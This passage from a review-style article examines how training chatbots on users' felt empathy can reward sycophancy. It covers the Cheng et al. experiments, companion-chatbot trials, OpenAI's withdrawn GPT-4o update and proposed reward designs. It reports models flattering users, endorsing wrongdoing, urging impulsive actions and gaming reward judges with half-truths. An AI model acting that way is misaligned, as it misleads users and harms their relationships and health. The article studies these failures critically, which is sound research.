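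The correlation also doesn't show that empathy caused the recovery. Clients who are getting better may give their therapist credit for understanding them, and people who trust others easily may both feel understood and recover faster. In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) acknowledge both kinds of problem in studies that use events in therapy to predict outcomes.

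That later review examined empathic reflections, statements therapists make to show they have understood, such as a paraphrase or a guess at an unspoken feeling. Across 43 samples with 2,710 clients, the presence or frequency of reflections had almost no relation to how well sessions or treatments went. The average may be slightly too low, because the reviewers entered a correlation of zero when a study reported only that a result was not significant. They also counted reflections regardless of quality. In one of their examples, a therapist guessed wrongly about a client's self-criticism and missed signs that the client was about to disagree, which caused a small rupture between them.

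Therapists whom people see as empathetic tend to have clients who do better, but making more empathetic statements doesn't seem to help by itself. A chatbot that paraphrases and validates in nearly every reply is copying those statements. Elliott and colleagues think the benefit depends on timing, delivery and adjustment to the client's response.

### Why the correlation may not survive training

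A correlation among therapists reflects the ways in which therapists happen to differ, and a model can differ from them in other ways. Suppose that a client's felt empathy is

F = U + P,

where U is how well the therapist understands the client and P is how much the therapist pleases the client by agreeing. Suppose also that the benefit is

B = U − P + E,

so that understanding helps and agreement harms, while E covers everything else that affects recovery. If U, P and E vary independently, the covariance of F and B is Var(U) − Var(P). With invented variances of 4 for U, 1 for P and 18 for E, the correlation is 3/√(5 × 23) ≈ .28, the same as in the meta-analysis.

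A developer who sees this correlation might train a model to raise F. If training raises U by two points, users gain two points of benefit, but if it raises P by two points instead, they lose two points of benefit while reporting the same increase in felt empathy. The correlation was positive only because these therapists differed more in understanding than in agreeableness. Training and supervision may keep human therapists from flattering their clients much, but the experiments with simulated users found that models can learn to endorse people for a reward.

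The meta-analysis does not show that agreement harms clients, and the example would have a different outcome if agreement were harmless. To find out whether it is, researchers have to vary what people hear and observe the effects.

### Hearing that you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this for quarrels like Owen's. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The test material included 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as lying about having sent some documents. The models endorsed 51% of the Reddit posters and 47% of the possibly harmful actions.

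The paper reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this figure appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged across the results for three sets of material (48, 51 and 47). On the advice questions, humans endorsed the user in 39.1% of the replies that took a clear position. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at about 58%, but the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, gives rates of 77% to 94% for the individual models, with an average of about 87%. The models therefore endorsed users about 2.2 times as often as people did, a gap of about 48 percentage points. The overall average treats the human rate as zero for the other two sets, the Reddit posts and the harmful actions. For the Reddit posts it is zero by design, since the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned, but they give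 no human rate for the harmful actions.

The size of the gap also depends on which replies are counted. Most replies to the advice questions, whether from models or people, neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action, and the main measure excludes them. With those replies included, the preprint's figures imply that people explicitly endorsed the user about 12% of the time and the models about 25%, with individual models ranging from 11% to 40%. The models still endorsed users about twice as often, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

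Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit posts and read a single reply. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers assigned some participants to replies that endorsed their conduct and others to replies that criticised it. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism, on seven-point scales (trust runs from 0 to 7).

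| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the responder's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
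| Willingness to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants preferred the endorsing replies, which made them less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise put things right. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after endorsing ones.

In these experiments, the harm came from endorsement rather than warmth. In the live chat, GPT-4o had the same instructions in both conditions to be polite, respectful and empathetic, and to acknowledge feelings when appropriate. In the first experiment, a friendly, human-sounding style had no significant effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and leaving it out is how the chatbot misled Owen with a half-truth.

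An important weakness of the comparison is that no group talked to a neutral version of GPT-4o. The critical version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so we can't tell from the results how much endorsement made people more self-righteous and how much criticism made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. They also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live chat, so some participants may have been in the right, and persuading them to apologise wouldn't clearly be a benefit.

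The experiments didn't measure felt empathy either. Ratings of quality and trust probably rise with it, as they did in other studies, but how closely they follow it is uncertain. The difference in quality ratings was also modest, at 0.46 points on a 7-point scale. That was an increase of about 9%, so the critical chatbot must have scored roughly 5. People evidently tolerate a good deal of polite disagreement, but training acts on even a small difference in ratings.

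When participants believed that an AI had written a reply, they rated it lower for quality and trust, but its effect on their judgement did not change significantly. To be "informed" in the sense of the repaired definition, a user would also need to know, among other things, that the researchers had told the AI which side to take. Cheng and colleagues told participants in the live chat about this instruction after collecting their ratings. If they had then asked for the ratings again, they would have learned how many participants still valued the endorsement.

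### A week of conversations, and a month

Studies need to follow people over time to show whether they become less lonely or more dependent. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed chatbot users for a week. Their loneliness fell after each daily session, and on four of the seven days it was significantly lower afterwards than in a control group. Participants got more relief than they had expected. But the control group's loneliness also fell over the week, so the chatbot didn't cause all of the improvement. Measurements taken straight after a session also can't show how long the relief lasts.

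In a four-week trial run jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). ChatGPT replied in text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and participants talked about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

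On average, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent socialising. Nobody went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. The comparisons between groups are more informative:

- *Voice.* People with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text, after adjustment for how long they talked. The engaging voice had the lowest dependence.
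- *Topic.* People with personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.
- *Time.* People who talked for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence and problematic use.

The result for the engaging voice suggests that a more emotionally expressive chatbot need not make people dependent, but that result is adjusted for how long people talked. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so the design probably led them to talk for longer. Comparing people who talked for equally long excludes any harm caused by the extra time, and may compare different sorts of people. Participants chose how long to talk, so the findings about time are correlations, and lonely people may simply have talked more. All these effects were small, with coefficients for loneliness of 0.02 to 0.04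 on a scale from 1 to 4.

### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that comes closer to testing felt empathy. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

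They controlled its behaviour with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal numbers that researchers can add to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The trait here was relationship-seeking, which includes humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of investment in the user. Each participant talked to a model set to one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely sociable). The researchers also assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. The table shows the average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, in points out of 100 unless marked otherwise.

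| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
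| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The relationship-seeking versions made people feel more understood and more attached, but did not improve their emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing) or their social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social connection). People's mood was about 2.5 points better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but this advantage shrank over the month.

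These figures provide a rough test of whether the correlation from psychotherapy also holds for chatbots. If the correlation were entirely causal, one standard deviation more felt empathy would produce 0.28 standard deviations more benefit. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation can't exceed about 50, so a rise of 10.3 points is at least 0.21 standard deviations. The predicted benefit is then at least 0.28 × 0.21 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations, or about 0.12 if the standard deviation was a more realistic 25. The confidence interval for emotional health is −0.05 to 0.05, so the trial largely rules out a benefit of the predicted size. The interval for social health reaches 0.10, so the trial rules out less there.

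This finding is limited because most participants were not patients and may have had little room to improve. The steering vector also changed many things at once, and some, such as invented experiences, could have cancelled a benefit from feeling understood. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show that chatbots in general don't help people.

A developer who collected ratings only in the first session would estimate the appeal of relationship-seeking at nearly three times what it was by the twentieth. People got used to the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the reserved ones more. People in every group felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions, while sadness at the end of conversations grew.

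Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" increasing without a matching increase in "liking", as can happen in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their attachment rose while their enjoyment fell. They estimate that one additional person would fit this profile for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The method was less clinical than the label suggests, because it relied on the direction of each person's trend, so someone whose ratings barely moved could still fit the profile. The researchers also let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot. Although 44% did so, the average rate was not significantly higher for the relationship-seeking versions.

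Users' attachment and wish for future companionship peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of about +0.5, and people liked the most intense version less. A developer who maximised attachment would therefore stop at moderate friendliness, which users might not find suspicious. The median model released in 2025 behaved like a model set to about +0.28.

People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the politics group's was better. Emotional conversations may therefore have taken time from something better, rather than harming anyone, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Also, someone who must discuss feelings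 every weekday may benefit less than someone who looks for support after a bad day.

Kirk and colleagues point out that they emulated general-purpose AI, not AI trained for therapy. A therapy chatbot may also teach techniques, such as planning activities or questioning anxious thoughts. If patients recovered faster with such a chatbot than on a waiting list, the reason could be the techniques, the regular contact or the felt empathy. To isolate the effect of felt empathy, researchers would have to give a comparison group the same techniques from a chatbot that made people feel less understood.

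### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in most of its tests, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

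Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

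OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. As well as flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

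A large developer with several layers of testing released a markedly sycophantic model, partly because real users approved of it. This single case shows that the problem can occur outside experiments with simulated users whom researchers designed to reward flattery.

We can't conclude from this case that the thumbs-up reward was the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, describes its explanation as an early assessment, and has not published the results of training the same model without that reward. The A/B test was a controlled comparison, but it measured what users liked and how they used the model, not whether the model had misled them. A thumbs-up also doesn't necessarily mean that a user felt understood, since people give one for working code or a good recipe. User feedback after the release was among the signals that led OpenAI to reverse it, so people's responses can expose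 sycophancy as well as encourage it.

### What a better trial would need

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because participants differed only in what the AI told them. But they measured intentions within minutes and did not check what participants did later, so someone who was reluctant to apologise at the end of the chat may have apologised the next day.

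The month-long trials could have detected a change in ordinary users' health, but not a rare, serious harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial the size of Kirk and colleagues' would include about two such people, split between different versions of the chatbot, and the trial's safety monitoring might protect even them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so the same rate would mean 500,000 people seriously harmed. Reports of incidents can reveal harms on that scale, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell which ones the chatbot caused.

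Four weeks is also too short to detect some of the effects that worry psychologists. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Association for Psychological Science that people who take every problem to an AI may not develop the skills to handle problems themselves. This "emotional offloading" might matter most for adolescents, but the two four-week trials mainly followed adults who already had those skills. The effect could also be positive. Ong mentions ElliQ, a companion robot that prompts older people to contact their families, and a trial that measured only time spent with the robot would miss that benefit.

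None of these experiments used a model trained to make people feel understood. Cheng and colleagues and Fang and colleagues changed a model's instructions, and Kirk and colleagues steered a model towards sociability. For a direct test, researchers would assign people to a model trained on felt empathy, the same model without that training, or no chatbot, and follow them for a year. They would record how understood participants felt each week, alongside their symptoms, their friendships and whether they saw a doctor when they needed one. They would also need reports from partners, friends and relatives, because a user who feels understood may not notice that he has lost touch with people close to him.

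## Targets proposed in place of felt empathy

If people can feel more understood without being any better off, a developer could try to train a model directly on whether they benefit. Other proposals are to penalise certain replies, decide beforehand whether a message calls for empathy, or score whole conversations. AI companies have also published rules for their models, and a few laws now apply to chatbots.

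### Long-term well-being

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. People would keep the ordinary model for tasks like coding, where they can judge success immediately. In the new mode, the developer would contact consenting users days or weeks after a conversation to ask about regret, clarity or progress towards their goals.

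Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but rating each reply separately will reward it every time. Repeated over several weeks, that answer can delay an honest look at the relationship.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- *Markers in each reply.* A judge checks whether the reply helps the user tolerate uncertainty, invites them to consider another perspective and keeps support separate from endorsement. Researchers would first have to show that these markers predict later outcomes.
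- *Predicted outcomes.* A second model learns to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and its predictions help to reward individual replies.
- *Comparisons of whole conversations.* Training favours conversations that led to less regret or more clarity, which requires reports from real users.

For predicted outcomes, they suggest potential-based shaping. In its simplest form, each reply earns a bonus equal to the change in the prediction, Φ(after) − Φ(before). If the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after one reply and falls to 0.4 after the next, the bonuses are +0.2 and −0.3. The method resets Φ to zero at the end, so the bonuses in any conversation add up to −Φ(start), whatever the model wrote. The bonuses therefore show which replies helped without changing which conversation scores highest overall. This holds only if the real outcome stays in the reward. A developer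 who saved money by rewarding the final prediction instead would be training the model to write replies that the predictor scores highly.

Real outcomes are hard to collect. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions of a model, a developer would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.05² ≈ 6,300 answers for each version. A large company could manage that for a few comparisons, but training requires comparisons between far more kinds of reply. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are noisy and could encourage surveillance, but argue that developers already optimise proxies such as engagement, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits.

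A later report can also mislead. If the chatbot had convinced Owen that his sister was to blame for the quarrel, he would have little regret to report. Anderson and colleagues also want limits on harm to other people. The reward would then account for harm to his sister, but someone would have to ask her about it.

Critics could also object that a company should not decide what is good for its users. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the model acts as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them. The model would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Choice also lets someone who wants to hear that they were right switch modes when the coach disagrees. Nobody has yet trained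 the mode they describe.

### A penalty for mirroring

*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (Jiao, Murali and Afroogh, 2026) focuses on adolescents, who learn to handle anxiety partly by coping with manageable stress. The adults who rate replies tend to prefer comfort to challenge, and they never see how the teenager is doing six months later. Despite its title, the paper contains no new data on young people. It cites a correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking among 666 participants, but this result doesn't concern emotions or show cause.

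Their remedy subtracts a penalty when a reply copies the user's mood:

R_stoic(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) − λ · max(0, sim(E(x), E(y)) − τ).

*x* is the user's message and *y* the reply. *E* is an existing sentiment model that converts each text into numbers, and sim is the cosine similarity between them. Jiao and colleagues suggest a weight λ of 0.1 and a threshold τ of 0.3. A reply with a similarity of 0.3 or less has no penalty, and one with a similarity of 0.8 has a penalty of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05. The threshold is there to stop the model from learning to be hostile, since moving further from the user's mood earns no extra reward once the similarity is below 0.3.

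The largest possible penalty, for a similarity of 1, is 0.07. Its effect depends on the scale of R_helpful, which Jiao and colleagues don't specify. In the earlier invented example of Owen's ratings, the soothing reply scored 0.15 higher than the honest one on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is about twice the maximum penalty, so the soothing reply would still score higher.

The formula also compares only tone, not content. "I'm sorry, that sounds frightening" is probably closer in tone to a frightened message than "You'll be absolutely fine!" is. The formula could therefore penalise validation but not false reassurance, and a model could exploit this by always being cheerful.

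Jiao and colleagues add two other mechanisms. In the first, an AI judge would give higher scores to replies that separate feelings from facts and encourage users to solve problems themselves. This addresses the harm they describe more directly, because the judge assesses what the reply says. In the second, a classifier would estimate how agitated the user is and, above some level, switch the model into a "stoic" mode with less emotional language and no unconditional validation. The model would therefore be least warm towards the most upset users. Jiao and colleagues recognise that a model in this mode might respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, and want crisis safeguards to override the mode. They trained no model, and call their values for λ and τ a "theoretical baseline".

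### Deciding whether a message calls for empathy

Someone who asks when a vaccine is due may want only a date. Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, classify a patient's question before anyone answers it, which could prevent the uniform warmth of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. Their framework has two yes-or-no labels:

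- *Emotional reaction*: whether the question calls for warmth or concern, for instance because the symptoms are serious or the patient is very upset.
- *Interpretation*: whether the reply should show an understanding of the patient's feelings or circumstances.

If neither applies, the reply can keep to the facts.

Two trained annotators in Pakistan, neither a clinician, labelled 1,296 real questions. They gave the same label for emotional reactions on 981 questions and for interpretations on 898. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance and have a maximum of 1, were 0.52 and 0.40. Randhawa and colleagues then trained a small language model on the labels, and it correctly predicted 92% of the held-out labels for emotional reactions and 87% for interpretations. Always answering "yes" would have scored just over 50%.

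Those percentages exclude the 24% and 31% of questions on which the annotators disagreed, which are presumably the hardest. In one such question, about pain and the menstrual cycle, the female annotator saw distressing uncertainty and the male annotator saw a factual request.

Judging severity was also difficult. Randhawa and colleagues reviewed 25 questions in which GPT-4o identified serious symptoms but the annotators didn't. The researchers agreed with GPT-4o's labels in 40% of these, including complications after a liver transplant. In 44%, such as a numb lip after dental work, they thought the labels overstated the severity.

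A model can't manipulate the label on a message that the user has already sent, though it could draw out more distress in a longer conversation. The larger weakness is that the label doesn't distinguish good empathy from bad. Owen's message calls for some empathy, and both the half-truth and the honest reply provide it. Randhawa and colleagues tested the labels but not replies based on them, and they want clinicians to make the final decisions.

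### Scoring the course of a conversation

A reassuring reply may be harmless once but useless by the tenth time. To detect this, *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) has a model talk to a simulated user with a detailed personality and history. The user needs to be understood, to have their feelings accepted and to feel able to act. A judge model first estimates how large each need is, then repeatedly records whether the conversation has reduced or increased it.

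The score for each step is

ΔE = **v** · **v*** = |**v**| cos θ,

where **v** is the progress on the three needs, **v*** is a direction of length 1 that points towards meeting them all, and θ is the angle between the two. Suppose Owen's needs are 3 for understanding, 4 for feelings and 0 for action, so that **v*** is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The half-truth might improve his feelings by 2 but set back his understanding of the quarrel by 2, which scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. An honest reply that improves both by 1 scores 1.4. A large effect in the wrong direction earns little or nothing.

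Zhang, Zhan and colleagues tested the score in two ways. First, they kept 251 replies unchanged but altered what the simulated user needed. The score fell in 72.5% of cases, though the median change was small (−0.17). Second, they replaced 98 replies with platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of cases and, averaged across all cases, dropped by 4.36. On a version of the score that measured only a reply's strength, not its direction, the empty replies scored an average of 1.65 higher than the originals.

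These replacements were crude, yet nearly a fifth of them did not get a lower score. Training would push a model towards replies of that kind, and could also lead it to subtler ones, such as half-truths that the judge accepts as insight. The person who writes the scenario decides what the user needs, so if that person is mistaken, training would reward the wrong replies.

On 30 mostly difficult scenarios, Claude 4.6 Opus had the highest overall score, 107.2, and GPT-4o scored 33.7. Several models in the middle of the ranking kept reassuring the simulated user without making much further progress, a pattern that raters could easily miss if they scored replies one at a time. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues designed the scores for use in reinforcement learning but did not train a model with them.

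*HEART* (2026) also uses conversations with several turns, but its raters compare only the final replies. Twelve people and 16 models continued 300 emotional-support conversations. When raters compared a model's reply with a human's without knowing the source of either, they preferred the model's in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. The study again measures expressed empathy, since the raters weren't the people seeking support. The lead institution, Hippocratic AI, makes the model that ranked second.

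The benchmark is more useful as a test of AI judges. They agreed with human raters in 78.7% of comparisons, about as often as the humans agreed with one another (79.5%). On ambiguous cases, agreement fell to 61.3%, and when the AI judges differed from people, they tended to favour warm but generic replies. A developer who used such judges' ratings as the reward would risk teaching the model to give the stock reply that the three bereaved women received. In 20 conversations with angry or resistant people, the humans set boundaries or named the tension more often than the models, which tended to repeat reassurance.

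### What developers say they want

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, includes a section called "Respect real-world ties". It forbids relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and bars the model from escalating emotional closeness on its own initiative. Neither users nor outside developers can override these rules. If a user says they are lonely, the model may sympathise and ask what would help, but it may not say that talking to the user makes it happy. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced further principles for users aged 13 to 17.

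OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy and showing warmth that suits the context only as defaults that users or developers can change. OpenAI also commits to optimising replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to avoid sycophancy and to consider a person's long-term flourishing as well as what they want now. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a condition also included in the repaired definition of empathy.

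All of these are aims. OpenAI describes its rules as a target, not a claim about how its models already behave, and explains that a model can produce the right replies in training for unintended reasons. The rules also omit the details of training, so a reader can't tell from them how much users' ratings count toward the reward.

There is less public evidence about results. In Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company can train and test warmth and sycophancy independently. That fits the experiments in which models learned to disagree warmly, but the spokesperson gave no data. Search Engine Journal reports that an October 2025 update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards, according to internal evaluations and clinicians' reviews. Because those figures measure only whether replies met the company's standards,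 they don't show whether users were better off.

### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to distort, or does distort, someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

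Neither ban prohibits rewarding a model for felt empathy. A model that learned to target susceptible users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, might be illegal if it seriously harmed them. Lawyers could still dispute whether a tactic is "purposeful" if training produced it without anyone choosing it. Owen's quarrel would probably not count as significant harm.

American rules on companion chatbots mostly concern disclosure and crises. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to say that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York has similar rules. A company could follow all these rules and still train its model entirely on how understood users feel.

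### One request and three replies

Lena has epilepsy but hasn't had a seizure for two years. Her tablets make her foggy, and she plans to stop taking them tonight. She tells a chatbot that she is scared but sure she is right, and asks it to say that she'll be fine. Stopping epilepsy drugs suddenly can bring on dangerous seizures. The chatbot could send one of three replies:

- *Soothing*: "You know your own body, and you've earned this. You'll be fine."
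- *Candid*: It says that anyone would be tired of feeling foggy, warns her that stopping suddenly could cause seizures, and offers to help her ask her doctor about a different dose or drug.
- *Curt*: "Do not stop this medication without consulting your doctor."

No study has put this case to the candidate targets, so the table shows what their designs imply.

| Target | Reply it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
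| Felt empathy, rated at once | Soothing, probably | It gives her what she asked for |
| Repaired definition | Candid or soothing | Even after a seizure, she might say that the soothing reply understood her but gave bad advice |
| PERM's combined reward | Candid, if the judge sees that she needs more than comfort | A low score for understanding would pull down the soothing reply |
| Long-term well-being | Candid, if the follow-up comes late enough | The harm may take months to appear |
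| Mirroring penalty, added to users' ratings | Soothing | Its cheerful tone differs from her fear, so it escapes the penalty |
| Stoic mode | Curt | She is frightened, so the system suppresses emotional language |
| Applicability labels | Candid or soothing | Her message calls for empathy, which rules out only the curt reply |
| EMPA | Candid, if the scenario includes a need to understand the risk | The soothing reply sets back her understanding |
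| HEART | Candid, probably | The raters don't need the reassurance themselves, and the AI judges' criteria include safety |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | Candid | They ask for warmth without sycophancy |
| EU and US law | None | The rules restrict some conduct but don't rank replies |

Auditing the mix of training users would change how often the model met people like Lena, but not which reply they rewarded.

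The result for well-being depends heavily on when the follow-up takes place. In an invented example, 10% of people who get the soothing reply have a seizure within a week and 40% within a year. Those who have had a seizure rate their situation 1 out of 10, while the others rate it 9 because their heads are clearer. People who get the candid reply stay on some form of treatment and rate their situation 7. After a week, the average rating is 8.2 for the soothing reply and 7 for the candid one. After a year, the averages are 5.8 and 7. If the people who had seizures were too ill to answer the survey, the soothing reply would average 9 both times.
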